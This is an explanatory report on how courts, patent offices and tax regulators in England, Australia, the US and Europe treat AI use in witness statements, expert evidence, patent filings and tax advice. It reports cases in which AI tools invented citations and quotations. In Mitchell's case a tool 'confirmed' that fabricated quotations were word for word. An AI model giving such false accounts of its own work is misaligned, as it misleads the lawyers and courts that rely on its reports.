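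A page limit does not stop a litigant from citing invented cases, but it leaves room for fewer of them, and a judge can check a handful of citations in a few minutes. It works without requiring the litigant to disclose AI use or the judge to guess at it. Litigants can still use a chatbot to cut a long draft to five pages. However, exhibits are unlimited, so a litigant could move the rest of the draft into them.

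## Why do courts restrict AI more in evidence than in argument?

A judge can check a legal argument without trusting the person who wrote it, because the cases and statutes it relies on are public. If the argument is sound, it makes little difference whether a barrister or a chatbot wrote it. Judges cannot check testimony this way. If a driver remembers that a traffic light was red, the court can only hear the driver's account and let the other side question it. If a chatbot chose the words of the driver's statement, those questions test the chatbot's wording as much as the driver's memory.

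Judges may therefore welcome AI in submissions but distrust it in evidence. In June 2026 the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told a House of Lords committee that many judges found AI-assisted submissions from litigants in person "easier to digest", the law firm CMS reports. In April 2026 a High Court judge treated a litigant's evidence with caution because ChatGPT had been used on it.

That case, *Godwin v Godwin*, was a dispute between two brothers over how to lay their father to rest. The defendant and his former wife, who gave evidence for him, said they had written their own first drafts and uploaded them to ChatGPT for grammar, spelling and "presentation". They insisted that it had not added, removed or rearranged a word, but the court never received the drafts. Both statements called ChatGPT a "digital assistant", a phrase people seldom use in conversation, and Judge Klein could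 not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied it. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* records that he could not be sure the statements were in the witnesses' own words.

Courts worried about outside influence on witnesses long before chatbots. English law forbids anyone to coach a witness on their evidence, though a witness may learn how a courtroom works. In *R v Momodou* (2005), the Court of Appeal said that coaching helps a dishonest witness improve a story and may lead an honest one to shift emphasis unconsciously towards a version that seems better remembered.

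In *R v FGD* (2026), the Court of Appeal applied this to AI. The complainant in a rape trial, who was the only prosecution witness, had asked a chatbot for help to prepare for court. The chatbot summarised the complainant's account of the night and wrote 24 likely cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The trial judge decided this was coaching and halted the case, because the jury could not tell which evidence was the complainant's own.

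The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial. The complainant's main evidence was a police interview recorded years before the chatbot was involved, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. Coaching usually happens in private, but here the jury could read everything the chatbot had written. The court still said that lawyers and police should firmly discourage witnesses from preparing with AI. Complainants in sexual cases have a further reason to avoid it, because the defence may gain access to more of the contents of their phones.

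In both cases the outcome depended on whether the court had an account from before the AI was involved. *FGD* could go back to trial because there was a recording, while in *Godwin* the judge had nothing to compare the statements with. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) advises Australian lawyers to keep the first draft if they use a chatbot to tidy a witness's account.

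### From "generated" to "influenced"

In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council's working group proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not generated the content of trial witness statements. Generating would include "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the witness's evidence, but not transcribing it. In the Business and Property Courts, a lawyer may draft a statement only from a record or notes of what the witness said. The group recognised that AI-assisted statements could mislead unless someone was required to keep those notes or a recording.

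The group proposed no declaration for witness statements not meant for trial, as long as they bore a responsible lawyer's name, and took the same position on written arguments. Respondents to the consultation largely agreed about arguments but had "different views" on witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI*. CMS reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, both supported the declaration. The Bar Council argued that many AI tools enhance or suggest text, and so might lead witnesses to conclusions they would not have reached themselves.

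The October recommendation would have witnesses of fact make the declaration themselves, instead of their lawyers, and would extend it to rule out AI that had "influenced" the substance as well as AI that had generated it. Witnesses are more likely than their lawyers to know what they asked a chatbot at home. The new wording also covers AI use before drafting starts. A witness who rehearsed with a chatbot, as the complainant in *FGD* did, and then wrote every word of a statement unaided could have met the February test but probably not the October one.

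The October test may be looser in another respect. If a chatbot changed "I saw him hit her" to "I witnessed him strike her", the February proposal would have covered the change as rephrasing. Under the October wording, the witness could argue that the substance is the same, though the group's stated aim that witnesses give evidence in their own words weighs against that argument.

Legal Futures reported that the group was concerned with the result of using AI, not with the tool. *R v Gibson*, decided in September 2026, shows why that makes sense. A police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a victim personal statement, which tells the sentencing judge how the crime affected the victim. The officer wanted it to "make a judge or reader weep" and to secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal called this "deplorable" but let the sentence stand,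 because the sentencing judge had relied only on a few facts that the victim had actually described.

A ban on Copilot would stop harmless uses, such as Sir Colin Birss's checks on his own judgments, but the officer could still write an equally manipulative statement without it. Dolan and Hill (2026) argue similarly in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that the court objected to the corruption of the evidence, and that AI was only the means.

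A test of results is harder to enforce, however. According to Doughty Street Chambers' article, neither software nor people are likely to detect AI reliably in a document without an admission, an audit trail or some obvious sign. In *Godwin*, the witnesses mentioned the "digital assistant" themselves, and the judge might otherwise have had no reason to suspect its use. The declaration would at least force such witnesses to choose between admitting that they used AI and making a false statement to the court.

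### Testing the word "influenced"

Lawyers called the February declaration unnecessary and impractical, according to Janes (2026) in *AI Witness Statements Rules Risk Being Unhelpful To Lawyers*. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that they object to the October version because the word "influenced" is unclear and could cover routine preparation and research.

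The word already appears in the practice direction for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, in force since 2021, which tells lawyers to avoid anything that might alter or influence a witness's recollection. But the direction adds "so far as possible", according to the law firm Dechert, and *Momodou* has a similar qualification. The declaration, as reported, has none, and this matters for four common uses of AI.

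Transcription is the easiest task to allow. A lawyer may write down what a witness says, and the working group saw no objection to software doing it, though no rule requires the lawyer to check the transcript. An accurate transcript does not influence the evidence, but leaving out the words "I think" can make a guess read as a fact, so the witness should read the transcript before signing.

When a witness writes a statement in Polish, the evidence is in Polish, and English procedure requires a translation that the translator certifies as accurate. The February paper asked whether to accept publicly available machine translation if the party names the tool, since opponents could run the original through it themselves. But if a witness thinks in Polish, uses a chatbot to produce an English statement and keeps nothing else, there is no original to check it against.

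The hardest case is a chronology that jogs a witness's memory. A site manager might ask AI to put two years of emails in date order, see an entry for a March meeting and then remember a conversation there. The memory may be genuine, but AI prompted it, and a chronology that omitted the meeting might have convinced the manager that the meeting never happened. Reed Smith warns in *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* that AI-generated chronologies can change how a witness remembers an account. Proctor cites a 2024 paper by Samantha Chan and colleagues whose title reports that conversational AI "amplifies false memories in witness interviews".

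Lawyers routinely show witnesses documents, however, and a human-made chronology can mislead in the same way. Read literally, the declaration would stop the site manager from signing. According to Legal Futures, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers raised a related problem with the February version, that the documents a witness relies on may themselves be AI-generated. If the minutes of the March meeting came from an automatic summary, AI influenced the manager's evidence long before anyone considered suing. The sensible answer is to let the manager sign but disclose the chronology, so that the other side can compare it with the emails.

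The Association accepts the use of AI to correct grammar. The February paper lists grammar correction among the harmless administrative uses, but also suggests that a lawyer who uses AI to improve the grammar of a trial statement would go beyond what the Business and Property Courts allow. The two passages are consistent if the first refers to a spellchecker that underlines a word and the second to a chatbot that returns a new text. A chatbot that corrects "I seen him" may also change "he might have signed it" to "he signed it". Only the first draft would show the change, and *Godwin* shows what can happen when a witness does not produce that draft.

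The Council wants its proposed practice direction to include guidance on preparing witness statements, so the Civil Procedure Rule Committee could deal with these cases in that guidance. Carolino (2026) notes in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the declaration would not prevent the use of any particular tool. A list of permitted uses and a duty to keep the witness's first account would probably settle more disputes than another attempt to define "influenced".

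The committee will also have to consider small claims. Garfield Law, the AI-based firm, prepared the witness statements for a claim over a freelancer's unpaid fees and won the case at trial in May 2026. CMS notes that the rules for witness statements are much less strict in small claims. If the declaration applied there, a witness who used such a firm might be unable to make it, even though the sums at stake may be too small to justify paying a solicitor to draft the statement.

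### The stricter wording in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales's practice note SC Gen 23 already requires every affidavit or witness statement to say that AI did not generate its content. According to the Civil Justice Council's summary, the New South Wales test covers how the witness produced the document, while the English test also covers what shaped the evidence. A site manager who read an AI chronology and then wrote the statement unaided could probably sign it in Sydney, but perhaps not in London.

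New South Wales is stricter about using AI to polish text, because a chatbot that rewrites a sentence has arguably generated content even if the meaning stays the same. A party who wants permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit must give the court details of the proposed use. The English working group considered a similar procedure in February but by October had decided against requiring permission. The English approach suits courts that expect most office software to include AI. The Australian procedure tells a party before trial whether it may use AI, while there is still time to prepare the exhibit another way.

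### Experts: use it, but explain how

An expert's evidence is valuable for its reasoning, which another expert can examine and repeat. Courts can therefore let experts use AI if the experts disclose enough about how they used it. In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, which the Civil Justice Council cites, 20% had already used AI in that role.

In February the Council proposed that experts explain every use of AI except administrative ones such as transcription, and name the tools. The Law Society agreed. The Bar Council objected that experts would have no guidance on how much detail to give. The October version requires a declaration only where AI has generated or influenced the substance of the report, according to the Local Government Lawyer.

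At a conference for expert witnesses in November 2026, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the working group, said the declaration might describe the method, confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose and, in exceptional cases, name the tool. She advised experts not to wait for the rule. They should first check whether data protection, intellectual property or their regulator's requirements prevent them from using AI, and then discuss the intended use with their solicitors, even if their instructions do not mention AI. Experts who do not disclose their use of AI can expect searching questions in cross-examination, So (2026) reports in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*.

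The best-known failure came in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal case in Minnesota. An expert on AI and misinformation used AI to draft a declaration, which cited two academic articles that did not exist. Mosby, in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, reports that the court excluded the expert's evidence. The false citations had little to do with whether the expert's opinions were right, but a court that cannot trust an expert's citations has little reason to trust the parts it cannot check. Disclosing the use of AI might have led the other side to look up the articles sooner, but only checking them before filing would have prevented the exclusion.

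In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker used Copilot to help produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and a further report. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the evidence considerable weight. Disclosure would have helped less here because the problem was the opinion itself. Anyone with the data can rerun an engineer's calculation, but a social worker's assessment depends partly on that person's impression of a family, so it is closer to a witness's memory. Smith described the main risk to experts as "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent".

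Experts who use AI also need a record of what they asked it. In *Matter of Weber*, an American case, an expert's evidence was weakened because he could not recall his prompts. The law firm Ashurst advises lawyers to require experts to ask permission before using AI and to keep a log. A log is a better safeguard than a declaration written weeks later, since it lets the other side ask the same tool the same question and check whether it gives the same answer.

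### When the machine's output is the evidence

Sometimes a party offers a machine's output as evidence without an expert to defend it. In a car accident case, for example, a party might file a software reconstruction that estimates the other driver's speed at 52 miles per hour. Unlike a human witness, the software has no memory to contaminate, but nobody can cross-examine it.

The Civil Justice Council notes that deepfakes (realistic AI-generated text, images and video) already cause problems for the civil courts. In England, a party who suspects a forgery can serve a notice requiring the other side to prove the document authentic. That procedure establishes where evidence such as an accident reconstruction came from, but not whether its method is sound.

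Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony in US federal courts to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, so a party could no longer avoid Rule 702 by not calling one. The output of "simple scientific instruments" would be exempt.

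Law360 reported that by November 2026 officials were moving towards shelving the proposal. The burden on litigators is a serious objection. Ordinary cases contain a good deal of machine output, from phone location records to automatic valuations, and a party might have to prove the reliability of software it did not write. Defining AI is equally difficult. A thermometer is clearly a simple instrument, and a program that identifies a face in blurred footage clearly is not, but a modern speed camera could be classed either way. The rule might also backfire by leading lawyers to think that good enough paperwork can replace an expert.

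If the committee shelves the proposal, judges can still apply Rule 702 to experts who rely on AI, and the general rules on relevance and authenticity to other AI evidence. A judge could exclude the accident reconstruction under the general rules, but would have no express duty to examine its method first.

The Victorian Law Reform Commission has recommended a slower approach, in which a court-led group of experts would monitor whether Victoria's Evidence Act is adequate for AI-related evidence and report to the Chief Justice every year. This avoids fixing a definition of AI that may soon be out of date, but until the law changes, each judge will have to work out what to ask about a doubtful reconstruction.

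## What do patent offices allow applicants, examiners and appeal boards to do?

Patent offices let applicants use AI to write almost anything they file, as long as a person takes responsibility for it. The offices themselves use AI mainly to search and classify. The USPTO has been slower to let AI help write the reasons for granting or refusing a patent.

For a limited time, a patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making or selling an invention. The application describes the invention and includes a set of claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover. An examiner compares the claims with the prior art, meaning what was already public.

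Courts are stricter about AI in evidence than in argument, and a patent application contains some of each. The applicant describes what the inventor made and how well it worked, much as a witness would, and then claims as much protection as the law allows. But the USPTO applies the same basic duties to the whole document.

### Drafting, signing and filing at the USPTO

In April 2024 the USPTO reviewed its rules and decided that they already dealt with the risks of AI. Its notice to applicants and attorneys therefore does not ban any drafting tool, including those that write claims or replies to an examiner's objections. Applicants need not tell the office that AI helped with a filing unless the office asks or the use affects whether the invention can be patented.

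A human must sign nearly every paper and insert the signature personally. A secretary may not type an attorney's signature, even on the attorney's instructions, and neither may an AI tool. AI systems cannot hold an account on the office's filing system, and attorneys cannot sponsor them as support staff. An attorney may use an AI agent that fills in forms and uploads files by itself, but must make sure that it doesn't open or file papers in other people's applications. An agent that queries the office's databases too often will lose access without warning.

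Anyone who files a paper with the USPTO certifies that they believe its contents are true and have made an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances. This rule also binds inventors who file without an attorney, and its wording follows Rule 11, which governs filings in the federal courts. The USPTO states that "simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool" is not a reasonable inquiry. If someone breaks the rule, the office can strike out the paper, end the proceedings or refer an attorney for discipline.

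Patent applicants need to check the text before they file, because the law restricts what they can add to the description afterwards. Suppose an inventor tested a coating at 300°C and a chatbot wrote 400°C. A later correction might count as new matter, which the applicant may not add. If the mistake is in an earlier foreign application, an applicant who corrects it in the American one could lose the earlier filing date.

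Patent applications may include "prophetic" examples, which predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Applicants should write these in the present or future tense so that readers can tell them from real results. If an AI tool changes "the mixture will set within an hour" to "the mixture set within an hour" while polishing the text, the application falsely presents a prediction as a real result.

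Applicants must also tell the office about any prior art they know of that bears on patentability. AI can find the documents and fill in the form, but the person who signs must review every document listed and remove the clearly irrelevant ones. An attorney who files 600 documents from an AI search without reading them has probably broken the rule. Reading them all might not be enough, since the office can treat a large number of marginal documents as an attempt to cause delay.

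The USPTO warns trademark applicants against submitting AI-made specimens. A specimen shows the mark in use on real goods or services, and an AI image of a labelled bottle on a shop shelf doesn't prove that anyone has sold the product.

### When applicants must mention AI

As part of their duty of candour, applicants and their attorneys must tell the USPTO what they know to be material to patentability. Using AI to tidy a description would not normally be material. In 2024 the USPTO gave the example of an applicant who tries to patent versions of the invention that an AI drafting tool added and the inventor never thought of. If this leaves doubt about whether a person contributed enough to a claim, the prompts and the AI's answers might be material, in which case the applicant should submit them.

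In November 2025 the USPTO changed the test behind that example. Its *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* describes AI systems as tools that human inventors use, and it presumes that the named inventors are the actual inventors. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* explains that the old guidance had examiners ask whether a person's prompts made a significant contribution to each claim. Examiners now apply the ordinary standard of conception, which requires a person to have formed the idea of the invention, and they question inventorship only if the application names an AI system as an inventor. The Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patent cases, had already held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be a human being. The guidance does not bind the courts, so a competitor could still argue in a lawsuit that AI conceived the feature that made the invention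 new.

The rest of the April 2024 notice still applies. In April 2026 the USPTO listed it among its current guidance and had archived the old inventorship guidance. The duty of candour hasn't changed, so an applicant who knows that no person conceived a claimed feature should probably still tell the office.

The USPTO may widen the duty to disclose AI use. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's report on a USPTO webinar in April 2026, lists disclosure of the AI tools, models and training data used in inventing among the issues the office is monitoring. The firm advises inventors to start keeping records now. Records made at the time would also help an inventor who later has to prove conception in court.

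### Secrets and exports

An unfiled invention is often the most sensitive information a client has. The USPTO warns that if an AI company trains its models on what an attorney types, parts of that text may appear in answers to other people. Attorneys should read a tool's terms of use, privacy policy and security practices before entering anything.

Patent attorneys also face export rules, which seldom come up in court guidance on AI. If an attorney pastes the design of a guidance sensor into a tool that runs on servers abroad, the attorney may have exported the technology. Using servers in the United States doesn't remove the risk entirely, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can also count as an export.

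The licence that lets an American inventor file abroad covers only technical data that the inventor sends abroad to prepare a foreign application. An attorney who uses an overseas tool to draft an American application may need separate clearance from the Department of Commerce. Even if a contract keeps the client's data private, the attorney also has to ask where the servers are and who can access the data.

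### Two lawyers disciplined

A March 2025 USPTO order, *In the Matter of Anthony Matos*, ended a case against a New York lawyer handling his first trademark dispute. His brief defending a registered mark before the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board cited three cases that did not exist and misdescribed several real ones. The other side pointed out some of the errors in October 2023, but he did not correct them before the December hearing. The board then searched its own records and found more errors.

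Matos said he had taken the cases from blog posts and articles, and admitted he had not read the decisions. He had used generative AI to learn how board proceedings worked, but denied using it to draft the brief. The office publicly reprimanded him and ordered him to take two hours of training on generative AI in legal practice. It did not have to establish where the false cases came from, because a lawyer who cites a case without reading it breaks the rule whether or not AI was involved. His client still won, because the board accepted his argument that an earlier agreement between the parties barred the challenge.

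The second lawyer, the California patent attorney Brian Mitchell, did check his work, but he used AI to do it. The office reprimanded him in August 2026 over his preparation of a claim construction chart for a federal court. Such a chart sets out what the words of a patent's claims mean and cites supporting passages from the patent and its prosecution history, the record of what the applicant and the examiner said to each other.

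Mitchell uploaded this record to an AI tool and asked it for supporting quotations. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that he had the tool confirm that the quotations were word for word and then double-check its work. He then gave the results to a second AI tool, which "compounded the problem". None of the quotations from the prosecution history was real. He told the judge that both tools were "top of the line".

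Discussing *In re Mitchell*, Kline (2026) asks why the second AI tool did not save Mitchell. The notice suggests the legal answer, because if relying on one AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry, relying on two is unlikely to be one. Lawyers often assume that a tool invents less when they give it the documents to work from, but Mitchell had done that and the chart still contained errors. He could have caught them by searching the uploaded record for each quotation, with ordinary text-search software or by hand. The case also shows that the USPTO's discipline can reach documents filed in court, as Mitchell's chart was.

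### Chatbot answers as evidence of what a claim means

The EPO, which examines patent applications for most European countries, similarly makes applicants and other parties responsible for the content of what they file, however they prepared it (2026 Guidelines, General Part, section 5).

Its boards of appeal have gone further and refused to treat a chatbot's answer as evidence of what a claim means. This makes sense because a claim means what a person skilled in the field would have understood by it at the relevant date. Suppose a company applied in 2012 for a patent on a pump with a "flexible seal", and a competitor now asks a chatbot what those words cover. The chatbot learned from text of many periods and fields, and nobody in the case can tell which text shaped the answer. Rewording the question slightly might also change the answer.

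Some judges who consult chatbots about ordinary words think that variation in the answers is informative. The argument is weaker for patents, because the relevant reader is an engineer at a particular date and not the general public. A 2011 textbook on pumps is better evidence than a chatbot's answers, since the other side can read it and show that it was in use at the time. The USPTO lets parties use AI to identify evidence if they verify the facts themselves, so a party could ask a chatbot to find such a textbook and then file the relevant page.

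AI may also become relevant to whether an invention is too obvious to patent. The test is whether it would be obvious to a person of ordinary skill, and the USPTO is considering what that person can do now that engineers work with AI. If most engineers in a field would ask an AI tool how to stop a seal from leaking, and it would readily suggest the claimed solution, a competitor could argue that the solution was obvious, citing the tool's answer as evidence of what engineers can easily find. However, a model released after the application could not show what was obvious before it.

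### Searching and classifying

The USPTO announced its first AI search features for patent examiners in 2022. One of them, Similarity Search, looks for earlier documents that resemble an application's text, so an examiner can find a relevant patent that uses different words. Examiners of design patents, which protect the appearance of a product, can search images with DesignVision. The office gives the applicant the examiner's queries and the results, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

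In October 2025 the office began a pilot that sends applicants the results of an automated search before an examiner looks at the application. The software reads the application, searches American and foreign patent documents and lists up to ten in order of relevance. Applicants don't have to respond, but they can use the list to decide whether to narrow their claims, postpone the examination or abandon the application.

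Few applicants have joined. IPWatchdog reports that by 16 April 2026 the office had received 169 requests and granted 76, although it had room for 3,200 applications. It had waived the $450 fee in March to attract more. One attorney told IPWatchdog that three of the ten documents the search found were "at best tangentially relevant" and that the other seven were much less relevant. A single complaint is weak evidence of how well the search works. The office could provide better evidence by publishing how often examiners rely on the documents it finds.

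The trademark side of the office has moved faster. In March 2026 it launched Class ACT, which sorts new applications into the international classes of goods and services. The tool also assigns codes that describe any picture in the mark, and "pseudo marks", which are alternative spellings that help people search, such as "for you" for the mark "4U". Greg Dotson, a deputy commissioner, said the tool had turned this step from "5 months into 5 seconds". The USPTO's *Head of the class*, published after the office expanded another AI tool in July, reports that Class ACT had analysed 250,000 applications.

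According to IPWatchdog, examining attorneys review Class ACT's output before it takes effect. But the USPTO says the tool made waiting applications searchable immediately, which suggests that its codes have some effect before an attorney reaches the file. Suppose the tool gives a fox logo the code for a dog. Until someone corrects this, a business that searches for fox logos may miss the application and invest in a similar logo. The problem was worse under the old system, because nobody could search waiting applications by code for months.

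IPWatchdog says the two tools were received differently because their tasks differ. Classification has a fixed set of answers that a person can check quickly, while a search for prior art needs judgment about what the claims cover. That is plausible, and classification errors are also easier to spot. An attorney can see when a tool has labelled a fox as a dog, but an examiner given ten irrelevant documents doesn't know which relevant one is missing.

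### Using generative AI in examination

Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that a memo from the USPTO's chief information officer, Jamie Holcombe, once barred examiners and other employees from using generative AI for any purpose, citing security and bias. The office later built its own tool, Scout, and Holcombe announced in August 2025 that all staff would receive it. The technology news site MeriTalk reports that the office loaded its manual of examining procedure into Scout so that new examiners could ask it questions instead of their supervisors.

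Trademark examining attorneys have been able to use Scout, an AI tool, since 1 July 2026. It summarises information, analyses data, researches topics and drafts text for general audiences. The office's slogan, "Examining attorneys lead, tools support", makes the attorney responsible, as English judges are, but leaves unclear whether an attorney may use Scout's research to refuse a mark.

Patent examiners faced stricter rules. As of the April 2026 webinar, they could not use generative AI for official examination, although the office had given their supervisors a tool to test. The line between official examination and other uses is not always clear, because an examiner could ask Scout how the law treats late evidence in a real application and then apply the answer to that application.

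Over the following year the office planned small pilots in isolated systems, covering:

- claim construction, starting from the broadest reasonable reading of each claim
- summaries of the invention that point to their sources
- tables that match each part of a claim to a passage in the prior art
- analysis of whether the subject matter is eligible for a patent at all.

The English judiciary began with lower-risk uses, but several items on this list are close to the decision. If an AI tool interprets "fastener" to include glue, more of the prior art counts against the applicant, and every later step depends on that interpretation. An examiner can edit the draft, but its interpretation may already have influenced them.

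Stakeholders described four conditions as "not negotiable", according to Snell & Wilmer. Examiners must remain the authors and final decision-makers. The AI tool must trace every suggestion to a specific source, run in a secure environment, and work in a way people can explain and audit. The patent office promised not to expand the pilots without clear evidence of better quality. It will measure the time saved, the clarity of examiners' first responses, what happens after a final rejection, and how satisfied examiners are. These measures could all improve even if the office granted more patents that courts later strike down, so it should also have independent examiners recheck a sample of results.

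The condition about sources deals with the problem in Mitchell's case only if examiners follow the links. His chart also cited specific passages, and the office wants its tool to do a similar task, matching claim terms to quotations. The office could make the software discard any quotation it cannot find word for word in the source, as the tool for debt cases in Los Angeles does. This would stop invented quotations but not real ones that fail to support the point.

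The office has continued to develop these plans. In August 2026 Barry Schindler, by then acting commissioner for patents, gave a talk at Stanford on the agency's "examination-specific AI tool", according to Stanford Law School's *Patent Examiners Lead, Tools Support* (2026). In October he said that AI agents could help examiners finish a review within a year, because they could talk things through by phone (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). He seems to mean that examiners who spend less time on paperwork can settle more points with applicants directly.

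### The EPO's policy

The EPO (2025) has one policy for all its uses of AI, from patent searches to staff recruitment. It says that people will take all final decisions and remain accountable for them, and that the office will not blame its own mistakes on AI. The office already uses AI for translation, classification and a first search of the prior art. It sees potential to automate "considerable parts of the search", and plans to use large language models to bring examiners information from its manuals, guidelines and case law. Someone must verify this information.

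The EPO has borrowed the EU AI Act's method of sorting systems by risk, although the Act does not bind the EPO because it is an international organisation.

| Risk class | Examples in the policy | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Marking the exam that qualifies patent attorneys; selecting job applicants; weighing evidence in staff disciplinary cases | Testing, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight |
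| Limited | Systems that interact with people or generate content | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and make its output identifiable |
| Minimal or none | Everything else | A general assessment of impact and risk before use |

The EPO's high-risk list leaves out patent search and examination, so trainee patent attorneys' exam marks get more protection from AI errors than patent applications do. One explanation is that the list focuses on harm to individuals, while many patent applicants are companies. But a small inventor can lose a business over a wrongly refused patent, and the EPO's criteria for high risk include how much people depend on the outcome and how easily the office can reverse it.

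The EPO's list has no equivalent of the Act's high-risk category for software that assists judicial authorities. This gap matters more for the boards of appeal, which work much like courts, than for examiners, whom the category might not cover.

The EPO also tells its staff never to use AI-generated text in its papers or publications "without modification". This makes people look at the text, but changing a sentence does not show that anyone checked it. An official who had AI draft the minutes of a hearing would have to alter even a perfect draft, and could improve the grammar of a flawed one but leave a wrong date in place. Comparing the draft with a recording or with the notes of those present would be a better test.

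### The two offices compared

The EPO deals only with patents, so the trademark entries have no counterpart there.

| Task | USPTO | EPO |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant drafts a paper with AI | Allowed; a person must sign and check it | Allowed; the party is responsible for the content |
| Applicant discloses AI use | Only if the office asks or the use is material to patentability | No rule in the AI policy, which covers the office's own use |
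| Party offers a chatbot's answer on what a claim means | No specific rule in the 2024 notice | Boards have refused it as evidence |
| Office searches the prior art | AI search tools for examiners; a pilot sends results to applicants | AI carries out a first search |
| Office classifies applications | AI for patents and trademarks; attorneys review trademark output | AI for patents |
| Staff ask AI about procedure or case law | Scout answers questions from the examining manual | Planned, with verification |
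| Staff draft reasons with AI | Patents: barred in April 2026, pilots planned. Trademarks: Scout available, with examining attorneys in charge | Not on the high-risk list; staff must modify AI text |
| Final decision | Human | Human |

### Do the offices ask as much of their own staff?

The USPTO's written rules on checking are stricter for applicants than the EPO's are for its staff. USPTO applicants must review everything in a paper before filing it, whereas EPO staff should verify AI output independently "wherever possible". An examiner in a hurry could read that phrase as permission to skip a check that would take an afternoon, though the EPO may have meant only that some outputs, such as a ranking of 50 million documents, are impossible to check in full.

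The rules for applicants and examiners differ most clearly in searches. An attorney who lists ten documents from an AI search must have reviewed all ten. When the USPTO's pilot software finds ten documents, the examiner treats them like their own search results and lists only those used to reject a claim, according to Mondaq. This is reasonable in itself, since examiners have always looked through many documents and cited only a few. But the other documents appear on the patent only if the applicant submits them, which requires reviewing each one. A competitor who reads the patent may therefore not learn that the office's software found a document that the examiner set aside.

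In other respects, the four conditions for the patent examiners' tool are stricter than the applicants' duties. The tool would have to link every suggestion to a source, keep a record that others can audit and run in a secure environment. Attorneys may use any tool that protects their clients' information and don't have to keep a log. Mitchell's case suggests that attorneys would also benefit from the examiners' conditions.

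Neither applicants nor examiners have a general duty to mention AI. An applicant need not reveal that a chatbot wrote a reply, and the USPTO has not announced any duty for examining attorneys to say when Scout helped with theirs. The EPO's rule that people should be able to identify AI-generated content might require examiners to disclose AI use, but the policy introduces that category with the word "deep fakes", so the office may not apply it to an examiner's letter. DesignVision's search history is more useful to applicants than a disclosure, because it shows them where the examiner may have missed something.

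Attorneys and examiners differ most in the consequences they face for a mistake. An attorney who files an invented quotation risks a public reprimand. If an examiner's letter contains one, the applicant can point it out, but must pay an attorney to do so. The EPO partly offsets this imbalance by accepting responsibility for harm that its use of AI causes to outsiders and undertaking to put it right. Its staff answer to the office under their ordinary employment rules.

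Mistakes in the applicant's favour are harder to catch. In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong reason to check citations, and in Matos's case it did. During patent examination, normally only the examiner argues against the applicant. If an AI summary leaves out an earlier document that should have defeated the claims, the applicant has no reason to complain, and the competitors affected by the patent usually aren't involved. They can challenge the patent later, but at their own expense.

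## What do tax authorities and tax tribunals allow?

Tax advisers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia may use AI for almost any part of their work, including research, letters, advice and tax returns. Like patent attorneys, they are responsible for the result. Tax regulators also address whether clients should pay less when AI does the work faster, an issue court rules seldom mention.

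### The American alert

On 24 June 2026 the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issued Alert 2026-19 to people who represent taxpayers. According to Peck's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?*, the alert was the office's first guidance on generative AI and created no new duties. The office applied Circular 230, the existing regulations on practice before the IRS.

The alert does not ban any task. An adviser may ask a chatbot to research a deduction, draft a reply to an auditor or calculate a figure for a return. But the office wrote that "final decisions must always rest with qualified professionals", as quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*.

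The IRS lists lawyers, certified public accountants, enrolled agents (whom it licenses) and appraisers among the people bound by Circular 230, the rules for practice before the IRS. Practice includes preparing and filing documents, writing to the IRS and giving tax advice, so the rules can apply to these people even if they never attend a meeting. The list doesn't include unlicensed people who only fill in other people's returns, but the statutory penalties for disclosing a client's return information still apply to them.

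### Checking the work

Circular 230 requires advisers to use due diligence in preparing returns and other papers, and in what they tell clients or the Treasury. According to Current Federal Tax Developments, the office takes this to mean that advisers must thoroughly review all AI-written text, including its facts, citations and calculations, before it reaches the client or the IRS.

Under the Treasury Department's *Regulations Governing Practice before the Internal Revenue Service* (2014), an adviser who relies on another person's work is presumed to have exercised due diligence if the adviser took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. A chatbot is not a person, so an adviser probably cannot claim this protection for its mistakes.

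Suppose a memo gives the wrong limit for a deduction. If a junior wrote it, a partner who trained and supervised the junior can rely on the presumption. A partner who got the memo straight from a chatbot would have to show that they had checked it. If the junior got it from a chatbot, much would depend on whether the partner had taught the junior to check.

Advisers may generally rely in good faith on information from clients without verifying it, but must ask questions if it looks wrong, incomplete or inconsistent with other facts. If a client used AI to sort a year's receipts into business and personal spending, the adviser could accept the totals unless something looked odd. If the adviser's own software sorted the receipts, the adviser would have to check the results. This is a little perverse, because the client is less likely than the adviser to notice a mistake.

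The rules on written advice require reasonable assumptions, attention to all the relevant facts, and an explanation of how the law applies to them. The office warns that relying on an AI tool "may be unreasonable" if nobody can see how it works. Read literally, this would cover every large language model, since nobody can fully trace how one reaches an answer. But the office accepts AI drafts as a starting point if the adviser independently confirms the facts and the law. An adviser who can defend the conclusion from the statute and the cases should not need to explain how the model reached it.

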